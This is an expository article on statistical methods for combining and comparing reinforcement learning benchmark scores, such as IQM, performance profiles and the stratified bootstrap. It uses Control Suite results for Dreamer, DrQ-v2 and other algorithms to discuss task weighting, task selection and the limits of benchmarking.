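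Kim and colleagues also used eight tasks from Meta-World, a collection of 50 manipulation tasks for a robot arm. On four of them, they replaced the graded reward with a signal that shows only whether the arm has completed the task. Sparse rewards like this one make a familiar task harder without requiring a new one, but they mainly test exploration. They can also still leave little room for improvement. V-Simba's success rate was almost perfect on the hammer task with the sparse reward, although earlier methods had failed in some of their runs.

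## Combining task scores into one ranking

Training an algorithm on $M$ tasks with $N$ runs per task produces $M \times N$ scores. When comparing two algorithms, unless one does better on every task, which one looks better depends on how the researchers combine the scores.

Hafner and colleagues' results for the third version of Dreamer are a good test case. One table gives the returns of five algorithms learning from pixels on 20 Control Suite tasks after one million environment steps. The labels "task mean" and "task median" are swapped in the table's two summary rows, so all the averages below come from the individual task scores.

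### Five measures

Let $x_{m,n}$ be the return of run $n$ on task $m$, and $\bar{x}_m$ the average over the runs on that task. The mean and the median are

$$\text{Mean} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bar{x}_m, \qquad \text{Median} = \text{middle value of } \bar{x}_1,\dots,\bar{x}_M$$

The interquartile mean (IQM) pools the runs from all tasks, sorts them from $x_{(1)}$ to $x_{(MN)}$, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. If $MN$ is divisible by four,

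$$\text{IQM} = \frac{2}{MN}\sum_{i=MN/4+1}^{3MN/4} x_{(i)}$$

Hafner and colleagues' table has one average per task and no individual runs, so the last row below applies the same rule to tasks.

| Measure | PPO | SAC | DrQ-v2 | Dreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 206 | 226 | 705 | 786 |
| Median | 94.5 | 80.5 | 770.5 | 861.5 |
| Mean of the middle ten tasks | 112 | 100 | 766 | 851 |

Dreamer ranks first in every row, but the order of PPO and SAC varies. SAC has the higher mean because it is far ahead on a few tasks, mainly the pendulum and the cart-poles, while PPO is slightly better in the middle of the range.

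A mean doesn't show whether an algorithm is fairly good on every task or excellent on some and useless on others. The Control Suite limits the influence of any one task, since a return between 0 and 1,000 can move a 20-task mean by at most 50 points. Atari scores have no such limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) cites two algorithms with normalised scores above 50 on a single game, where 1 is average human play. A few scores that high can determine the mean over a benchmark.

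The median has the opposite problem. Dreamer could score zero on its nine worst tasks and its median would still be 861.5. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the IQM as a compromise, because it ignores extreme scores but averages the middle half. On a suite with difficulty tiers, the runs it drops come mostly from the hardest and easiest tasks. Dreamer could raise its return on "hopper, hop" from 227 to 600 without changing the last row of the table. The three humanoid tasks in the DrQ-v2 scheme supply an eighth of the runs, so if their scores are also the lowest, the IQM leaves out the whole hard tier. For anyone interested in those tasks, Agarwal and colleagues suggest the mean of the lowest quarter of runs.

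A performance profile avoids choosing one number. For every score $\tau$, it gives the share of runs that did better:

$$\hat{F}(\tau) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[x_{m,n} > \tau]$$

The area under this curve is the mean, and the median of the pooled runs is the score at which the curve falls to one half. Using the task averages again, Dreamer is above 800 on 65 per cent of tasks and DrQ-v2 on 45 per cent. But DrQ-v2 is above 977 on three tasks and Dreamer on only one, so the curves cross and neither algorithm is better at every level. A profile also doesn't show which tasks an algorithm is good at. Two algorithms that each score 700 on half the tasks and 300 on the other half have identical profiles, even if the tasks on which one scores 700 are those on which the other scores 300.

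The probability of improvement compares algorithms $X$ and $Y$ task by task. If $X$ has $N$ runs on each task and $Y$ has $K$, there are $NK$ ways to pair a run of $X$ with a run of $Y$. Let $W_m$ be the number of these pairs that $X$ wins on task $m$, and $T_m$ the number of ties. Then

$$P(X > Y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{W_m + T_m/2}{NK}$$

With one average score per task, Dreamer beats DrQ-v2 on 13 tasks, ties on one and loses on six, which gives 0.675 when the tie counts as half a win. The size of a win doesn't affect this score, so Dreamer's one-point lead on "cart-pole, balance" counts as much as its 657-point lead on "finger, turn hard".

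Comparing algorithms in pairs by how many tasks each wins may not produce a ranking. Suppose algorithms A, B and C score 900, 600 and 300 on the first task, 300, 900 and 600 on the second, and 600, 300 and 900 on the third. A beats B on two of the three tasks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so the results form a cycle. Averaging doesn't separate them either, because all three have a mean score of 600.

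Researchers sometimes also report the optimality gap. Agarwal and colleagues define it as the average amount by which runs fall short of a target score. In the Control Suite, with a target of 1,000, it equals 1,000 minus the mean. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) describes it as the proportion of runs that miss the target. These are different quantities, so optimality gaps from two papers may not be comparable.

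### The stratified bootstrap

Each of these measures would change with new seeds. The standard error for a single task doesn't apply directly to a median or an IQM, so Agarwal and colleagues use a stratified bootstrap, which estimates the variation by resampling the runs.

1. For each task separately, draw $N$ runs at random from its $N$ runs, putting each one back before the next draw. Some runs appear twice and others not at all.
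2. Calculate the chosen measure from the $MN$ resampled scores.
3. Repeat this many times. Agarwal and colleagues use 50,000 repetitions for the mean, median and IQM, and 2,000 for the profiles and the probability of improvement.
4. Sort the results and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95 per cent interval.

Stratified resampling keeps the number of runs per task fixed. To compare two algorithms, researchers can resample the runs of both and calculate an interval for the difference between their scores.

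The method needs fewer runs per task than a bootstrap on one task because it pools scores from many tasks. Agarwal and colleagues tested it on the 26 games of Atari 100k, using 200 runs per game of DER, a version of Rainbow for small data budgets. They repeatedly drew a few of these runs and checked how often the resulting interval contained the value computed from all 200. With 5 to 10 runs per game, intervals for the pooled measures contained that value at close to the nominal rate, while intervals for single games needed at least 20 to 30 runs. With only three runs per game, even the pooled intervals were too narrow.

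Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) give a much less encouraging figure in *Position*, advising against trusting bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 seeds per task. They ran eight algorithms about 334,000 times each on 14 small classic tasks, then drew 1,000 simulated experiments of each size from the results. With equal weights, however, the intervals in one of their plots were reliable at 50 seeds.

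Jordan and colleagues wanted the intervals for all eight algorithms to be right at the same time, and they scored each algorithm relative to the others, whose averages are also uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues checked one algorithm at a time against fixed reference scores. Ten runs may therefore be enough for an interval around one algorithm's IQM but far too few for a ranking of eight.

### The Control Suite results at 100,000 and 500,000 steps

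Around 2020, papers on learning from pixels often compared algorithms on six Control Suite tasks after 100,000 and 500,000 steps. Agarwal and colleagues collected results for nine algorithms, including the first Dreamer, CURL and DrQ, with ten runs per task. All except Dreamer had been presented as improvements on at least one of the others, usually because they had higher mean returns on individual tasks.

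The 95 per cent intervals around most of the mean scores overlapped heavily. Agarwal and colleagues also resampled the runs 200,000 times and ranked the algorithms each time. Most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they had supposedly beaten, and no algorithm was consistently first on the individual tasks. They concluded that many of the reported improvements were spurious.

That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence, because overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference. In their Atari study, the algorithm SPR's lead over DER wasn't significant with 5 to 15 runs but became significant with more. The re-analysis shows that the published data could not support the claimed order, though some of the improvements may have been real.

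A good summary measure can't correct for scores collected in a misleading way. CURL's published Atari scores were the best of ten evaluations during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by the same rule, it scored far higher than CURL, although CURL had looked better in the original comparison.

*Beyond Isolation* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem, although it follows their other advice. It reports the IQM with stratified bootstrap intervals over eight seeds, but calculates it from the highest return or success rate during training. It applies this rule to every variant, so the comparison is less unfair than CURL's. The rule still favours variants whose returns fluctuate more, and the bootstrap interval doesn't account for this bias.

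### How the tiers change Dreamer's lead over DrQ-v2

All 20 tasks in Hafner and colleagues' table have a tier in the scheme of Yarats and colleagues. Nine are easy, eleven are medium, and none are hard, because the table has no humanoid tasks.

| Tasks | DrQ-v2 | Dreamer | Dreamer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (9) | 903 | 885 | −18 |
| Medium (11) | 543 | 705 | 162 |
| All (20) | 705 | 786 | 81 |

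DrQ-v2 is ahead on the easy tier and Dreamer on the medium tier, so the overall gap depends on how many tasks each tier supplies. If easy tasks make up a share $w$ of the total, Dreamer's lead is about

$$162 - 180\,w$$

Easy tasks make up 45 per cent of the actual set, which gives a lead of 81 points over DrQ-v2. Dropping them, as Yarats and colleagues advise, would double the lead. DrQ-v2 would come out ahead only if more than 90 per cent of the tasks were easy, so choosing a different reasonable mixture changes the size of the lead but not which algorithm is ahead.

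The medium-tier scores come after only a third of the three million steps that Yarats and colleagues allowed.

A single task can greatly change these averages. DrQ-v2 leads on the easy tier only because of "finger, spin", where it scored 862 to Dreamer's 589. Without that task, Dreamer would lead the tier by 14 points. "Finger, turn hard" accounts for 41 per cent of Dreamer's total lead over the 20 tasks, and leaving it out would reduce the average lead from 81 points to 51.

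### Counting tasks, bodies or tiers

An average over tasks gives more weight to bodies with more tasks. The walker has three tasks (stand, walk and run) and the cheetah has one (run), so an algorithm whose settings happen to suit the walker benefits on three tasks, while one that suits the cheetah benefits on only one. In this table, the cart-pole has four tasks and the finger and the walker have three each, so three of the ten bodies account for half of the score.

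Tasks that share a body are also weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated tasks. In the extreme case, an algorithm's advantage would depend only on the body. If $w_b$ is the share of tasks that use body $b$, the average would then be as precise as one over

$$\frac{1}{\sum_b w_b^2}$$

equally weighted bodies, which is 8 for these 20 tasks. Real tasks are somewhere between the extremes, since "finger, spin" and "finger, turn hard" use the same finger and favour different algorithms.

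One remedy is macro-averaging, which means averaging scores within each group of tasks and then across the groups. The groups can be bodies or difficulty tiers. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) mentions this method as a way to stop one domain from counting too heavily.

| Equal weight for each | DrQ-v2 | Dreamer | Dreamer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 705 | 786 | 81 |
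| Body | 682 | 752 | 70 |
| Tier | 723 | 795 | 72 |

Dreamer wins by a similar margin under all three rules. The choice would matter more on the full set of 24 tasks, because the hard tier contains only one body, the humanoid. It would account for 12.5 per cent of the score if tasks were weighted equally, 8 per cent if bodies were, and 33 per cent if tiers were. Weighting tiers equally makes sense for someone who mainly wants progress on difficult control, as long as the paper explains that the humanoid accounts for a third of the score.

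Giving each body equal weight seems the best default if the aim is to predict performance on a new body. Its weakness is that the pendulum, which has one motor, counts as much as the quadruped. No set of weights is neutral, so a paper should publish the score for every task and let readers apply their own weights.

#### Letting an opponent choose the weights

Jordan and colleagues also studied an adversarial weighting, which aims to stop any algorithm from winning merely because the weights suit it. They first divide an algorithm's score on a task by a baseline's score on the same task, after subtracting the lowest possible score from both. The baseline can be any algorithm in the comparison. One player in an imaginary game then chooses a mixture $p$ of algorithms to get a high score, and an opponent chooses the weights $q$ on tasks and baselines to make that score low:

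$$\max_{p}\,\min_{q}\;\sum_i p_i \sum_{j,k} q_{j,k}\,\mathbb{E}\left[g_j(X_{i,j},k)\right]$$

Here $g_j(X_{i,j},k)$ is the score of algorithm $i$ on task $j$ relative to baseline $k$. The ranking uses the weights at the game's equilibrium.

For DrQ-v2 and Dreamer alone, the opponent would put about 70 per cent of the weight on "finger, spin" and 30 per cent on "finger, turn hard", the tasks where each algorithm does worst relative to the other. Both algorithms would tie at 0.78, and the other 18 tasks would get no weight. Adversarial weighting is useful for checking a claim that one algorithm is better whatever the weights, but it summarizes typical performance poorly and needs more data. With 100 seeds per task, Jordan and colleagues' intervals averaged 0.183 wide under adversarial weights and 0.150 under equal ones.

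### The choice of tasks as a source of error

A stratified bootstrap estimates how the result might change with new seeds on the same tasks, but not how it might change with different tasks. When Agarwal and colleagues resampled the tasks as well as the runs on Atari, the confidence intervals became much wider.

The 20 differences between Dreamer and DrQ-v2, with a mean of 81 and a standard deviation of 186, give a rough idea of the effect on the Control Suite. If the tasks were a random sample from a larger collection, a 95 per cent interval for the average lead across that collection would run from −6 to 168. Treating the ten bodies as the sample gives 3 to 138. Nobody drew the tasks at random, so neither interval should be taken literally, but more seeds would do little to narrow them.

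The choice of tasks can change which algorithm ranks first. There are 288 ways to build a smaller benchmark with exactly one task for each of the ten bodies, and the results range from an 8-point lead for DrQ-v2 to a 134-point lead for Dreamer. Any of these selections would look balanced in a paper because it covers every body. Dreamer leads in 280 of the 288, though, so its lead over DrQ-v2 is fairly robust.

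Dehghani and colleagues tested the same idea on larger collections of results. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, they averaged the scores of more than 55 models over every possible group of four tasks. The 70 groups produced six different winners and almost 60 versions of the top three.

They also compared seven algorithms for learning from stored data on nine Control Suite tasks. They measured how well the ranking on each task matched the ranking by overall mean, using Kendall's correlation, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The correlation averaged about 0.54, so roughly 16 of the 21 pairs of algorithms were in the same order on average. Seven algorithms are a small sample, and each task contributes to the overall mean, which slightly raises the agreement. Still, someone who chose an algorithm for one task by its overall rank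 would often have chosen badly.

Published subsets of the Control Suite differ in ways that could affect the combined ranking. The last column below gives the share of tasks in each subset that use a humanoid or a dog.

| Work | Tasks | Humanoid or dog |
|---|---|---|
| Yarats and colleagues, 2021 | 24 | 13% |
| Hafner and colleagues, 2023, from pixels | 20 | 0% |
| Lee and colleagues, 2025 | 28 | 25% |
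| Kim and colleagues, 2026 | 18 | 39% |

Kim and colleagues took 18 tasks from the Control Suite. In a paper from the same year, Zhao and colleagues also used 18 tasks, but they chose nine locomotion and nine manipulation tasks from four suites because these "remain challenging". The two papers' averages "over 18 tasks" therefore come from quite different tests.

Dehghani and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is especially prone to this problem because researchers have so much freedom to choose tasks. Copying an earlier paper's full list prevents them from choosing tasks based on their results, but it doesn't make the list representative.

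### Two versions of the hopper

To be useful beyond its own tasks, a ranking should at least hold on a very similar task. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) tested this with the hopper, a one-legged body that has to hop forward without falling over. Gym and the Control Suite both include a hopper and simulate it in MuJoCo.

The Control Suite's hopper has an extra joint in its torso that the Gym's hopper lacks. In the Gym, the agent gets bonuses for staying upright and for speed, gets a small penalty for effort, and starts a new episode when it falls. In the Control Suite, a fallen hopper gets no reward for the rest of the 1,000 steps, so useful rewards are rarer.

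Voelcker and colleagues trained SAC and two algorithms that combine it with a learned model of the environment, MBPO and ALM, using 30 seeds for each. On the Gym's hopper, SAC learned to hop and the two model-based algorithms did as well or better. On the Control Suite's hopper, SAC struggled but made some progress, while MBPO and ALM earned no reward. Someone who tested on only one of these benchmarks would therefore have recommended a model-based algorithm from the Gym results but SAC from the Control Suite results.

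The researchers also ran the Gym version without ending episodes early, to test whether early endings explained the difference. SAC and ALM scored about as well as before, and only MBPO got worse. The cause must therefore lie at least partly in the body, the observations or the rewards, which the experiment did not separate. A general weakness of learned models isn't the cause, because TD-MPC2, which uses one, does well on the Control Suite's hopper.

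A fourth algorithm, DIAYN, learns without rewards by looking for behaviours that a second network can tell apart. In its developers' experiments with the Gym's hopper, it found various ways of moving. When Voelcker and colleagues ran it in the Control Suite, it mostly learned to fall into a distinctive pose within the first 50 to 100 steps and stay there. If falling doesn't end the episode, lying still in 20 different positions is an easy way to produce behaviours that the second network can tell apart. Voelcker and colleagues describe examples from one run and don't measure how often this happens.

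An important limitation of the study is that Voelcker and colleagues took all four algorithms from papers that used the Gym and kept the original hyperparameters. Moderate tuning didn't fix the poor performance of MBPO or ALM, but a larger search might have. The result therefore applies most clearly to published implementations, which keep the settings used on their first benchmark. The study also tested only one body, and an average over many tasks might transfer better than a score on one.

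Even so, the hopper was a favourable case for transfer, because the simulator and goal were the same and the body was nearly the same. Voelcker and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which results will carry over from an intuitive category such as "hopper" or "legged robot". They want researchers to measure properties of tasks instead, such as how hard it is to find rewards by exploring, and to test whether those properties predict which algorithms do well.

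### Whether benchmarks are a good research method

Jordan and colleagues argue that benchmarking is a limited way to do research even when researchers do it properly. One of their objections is the amount of computation it requires. In their experiments on small tasks, identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of seeds per task. At DrQ-v2's published training times, running one algorithm with 100 seeds on all 24 tasks with the tiered budgets would take over four years on one graphics processor.

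They also object that a ranking shows which algorithm did well but not why. They recommend "scientific testing", meaning controlled experiments on how an algorithm works. Of the 144 empirical reinforcement learning papers they surveyed from NeurIPS 2022, 91 per cent included benchmark comparisons and 35 per cent included such experiments.

Jordan and colleagues' own example concerns exploration in a small grid of four rooms. Some agents got a bonus for trying unfamiliar actions, and others started episodes in places they had rarely visited. With 100 runs per method, the study measured how close each agent's estimates of future reward were to the best achievable ones at every position on the grid. Changing the starting positions improved behaviour over a larger part of the grid, which the return from the usual starting position would not have shown. None of the agents came close to the optimum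 everywhere, which raised a new question about their learning rates. A leaderboard would not have shown either result, though whether they hold for large networks and continuous control remains open.

One argument for common benchmarks is that researchers can't build on results they can't compare. *Open RL Benchmark* (2024) provides a shared collection of recorded training runs because older algorithms are hard to reproduce from incomplete code and changing software, especially for groups with little computing power. Sharing runs also weakens the objection about the computing power required, since one group can train a baseline with 100 seeds and everyone else can reuse the data, but only while the tasks, budgets and software stay the same. Despite their criticism, Dehghani and colleagues credit unified benchmarks with much of the progress in machine learning.

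The number of runs needed also depends on how close the algorithms are in performance. Jordan and colleagues found that well-separated algorithms needed far fewer seeds than similar ones, and that adding tasks reduced the uncertainty. Their largest figures apply to finding the best of several close competitors, which is often the least useful thing to know. A benchmark with ten seeds can still show that SAC from pixels, with a mean of 226, scores far below DrQ-v2, with 705.

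Jordan and colleagues would still keep benchmarks as a check that an idea works outside a carefully controlled experiment, but with weaker claims and with failures reported alongside successes. Benchmarks and controlled experiments can also use the same tasks. For example, Hoffman and colleagues used Control Suite returns to study D4PG's samples-per-insert ratio, without ranking D4PG against other algorithms.
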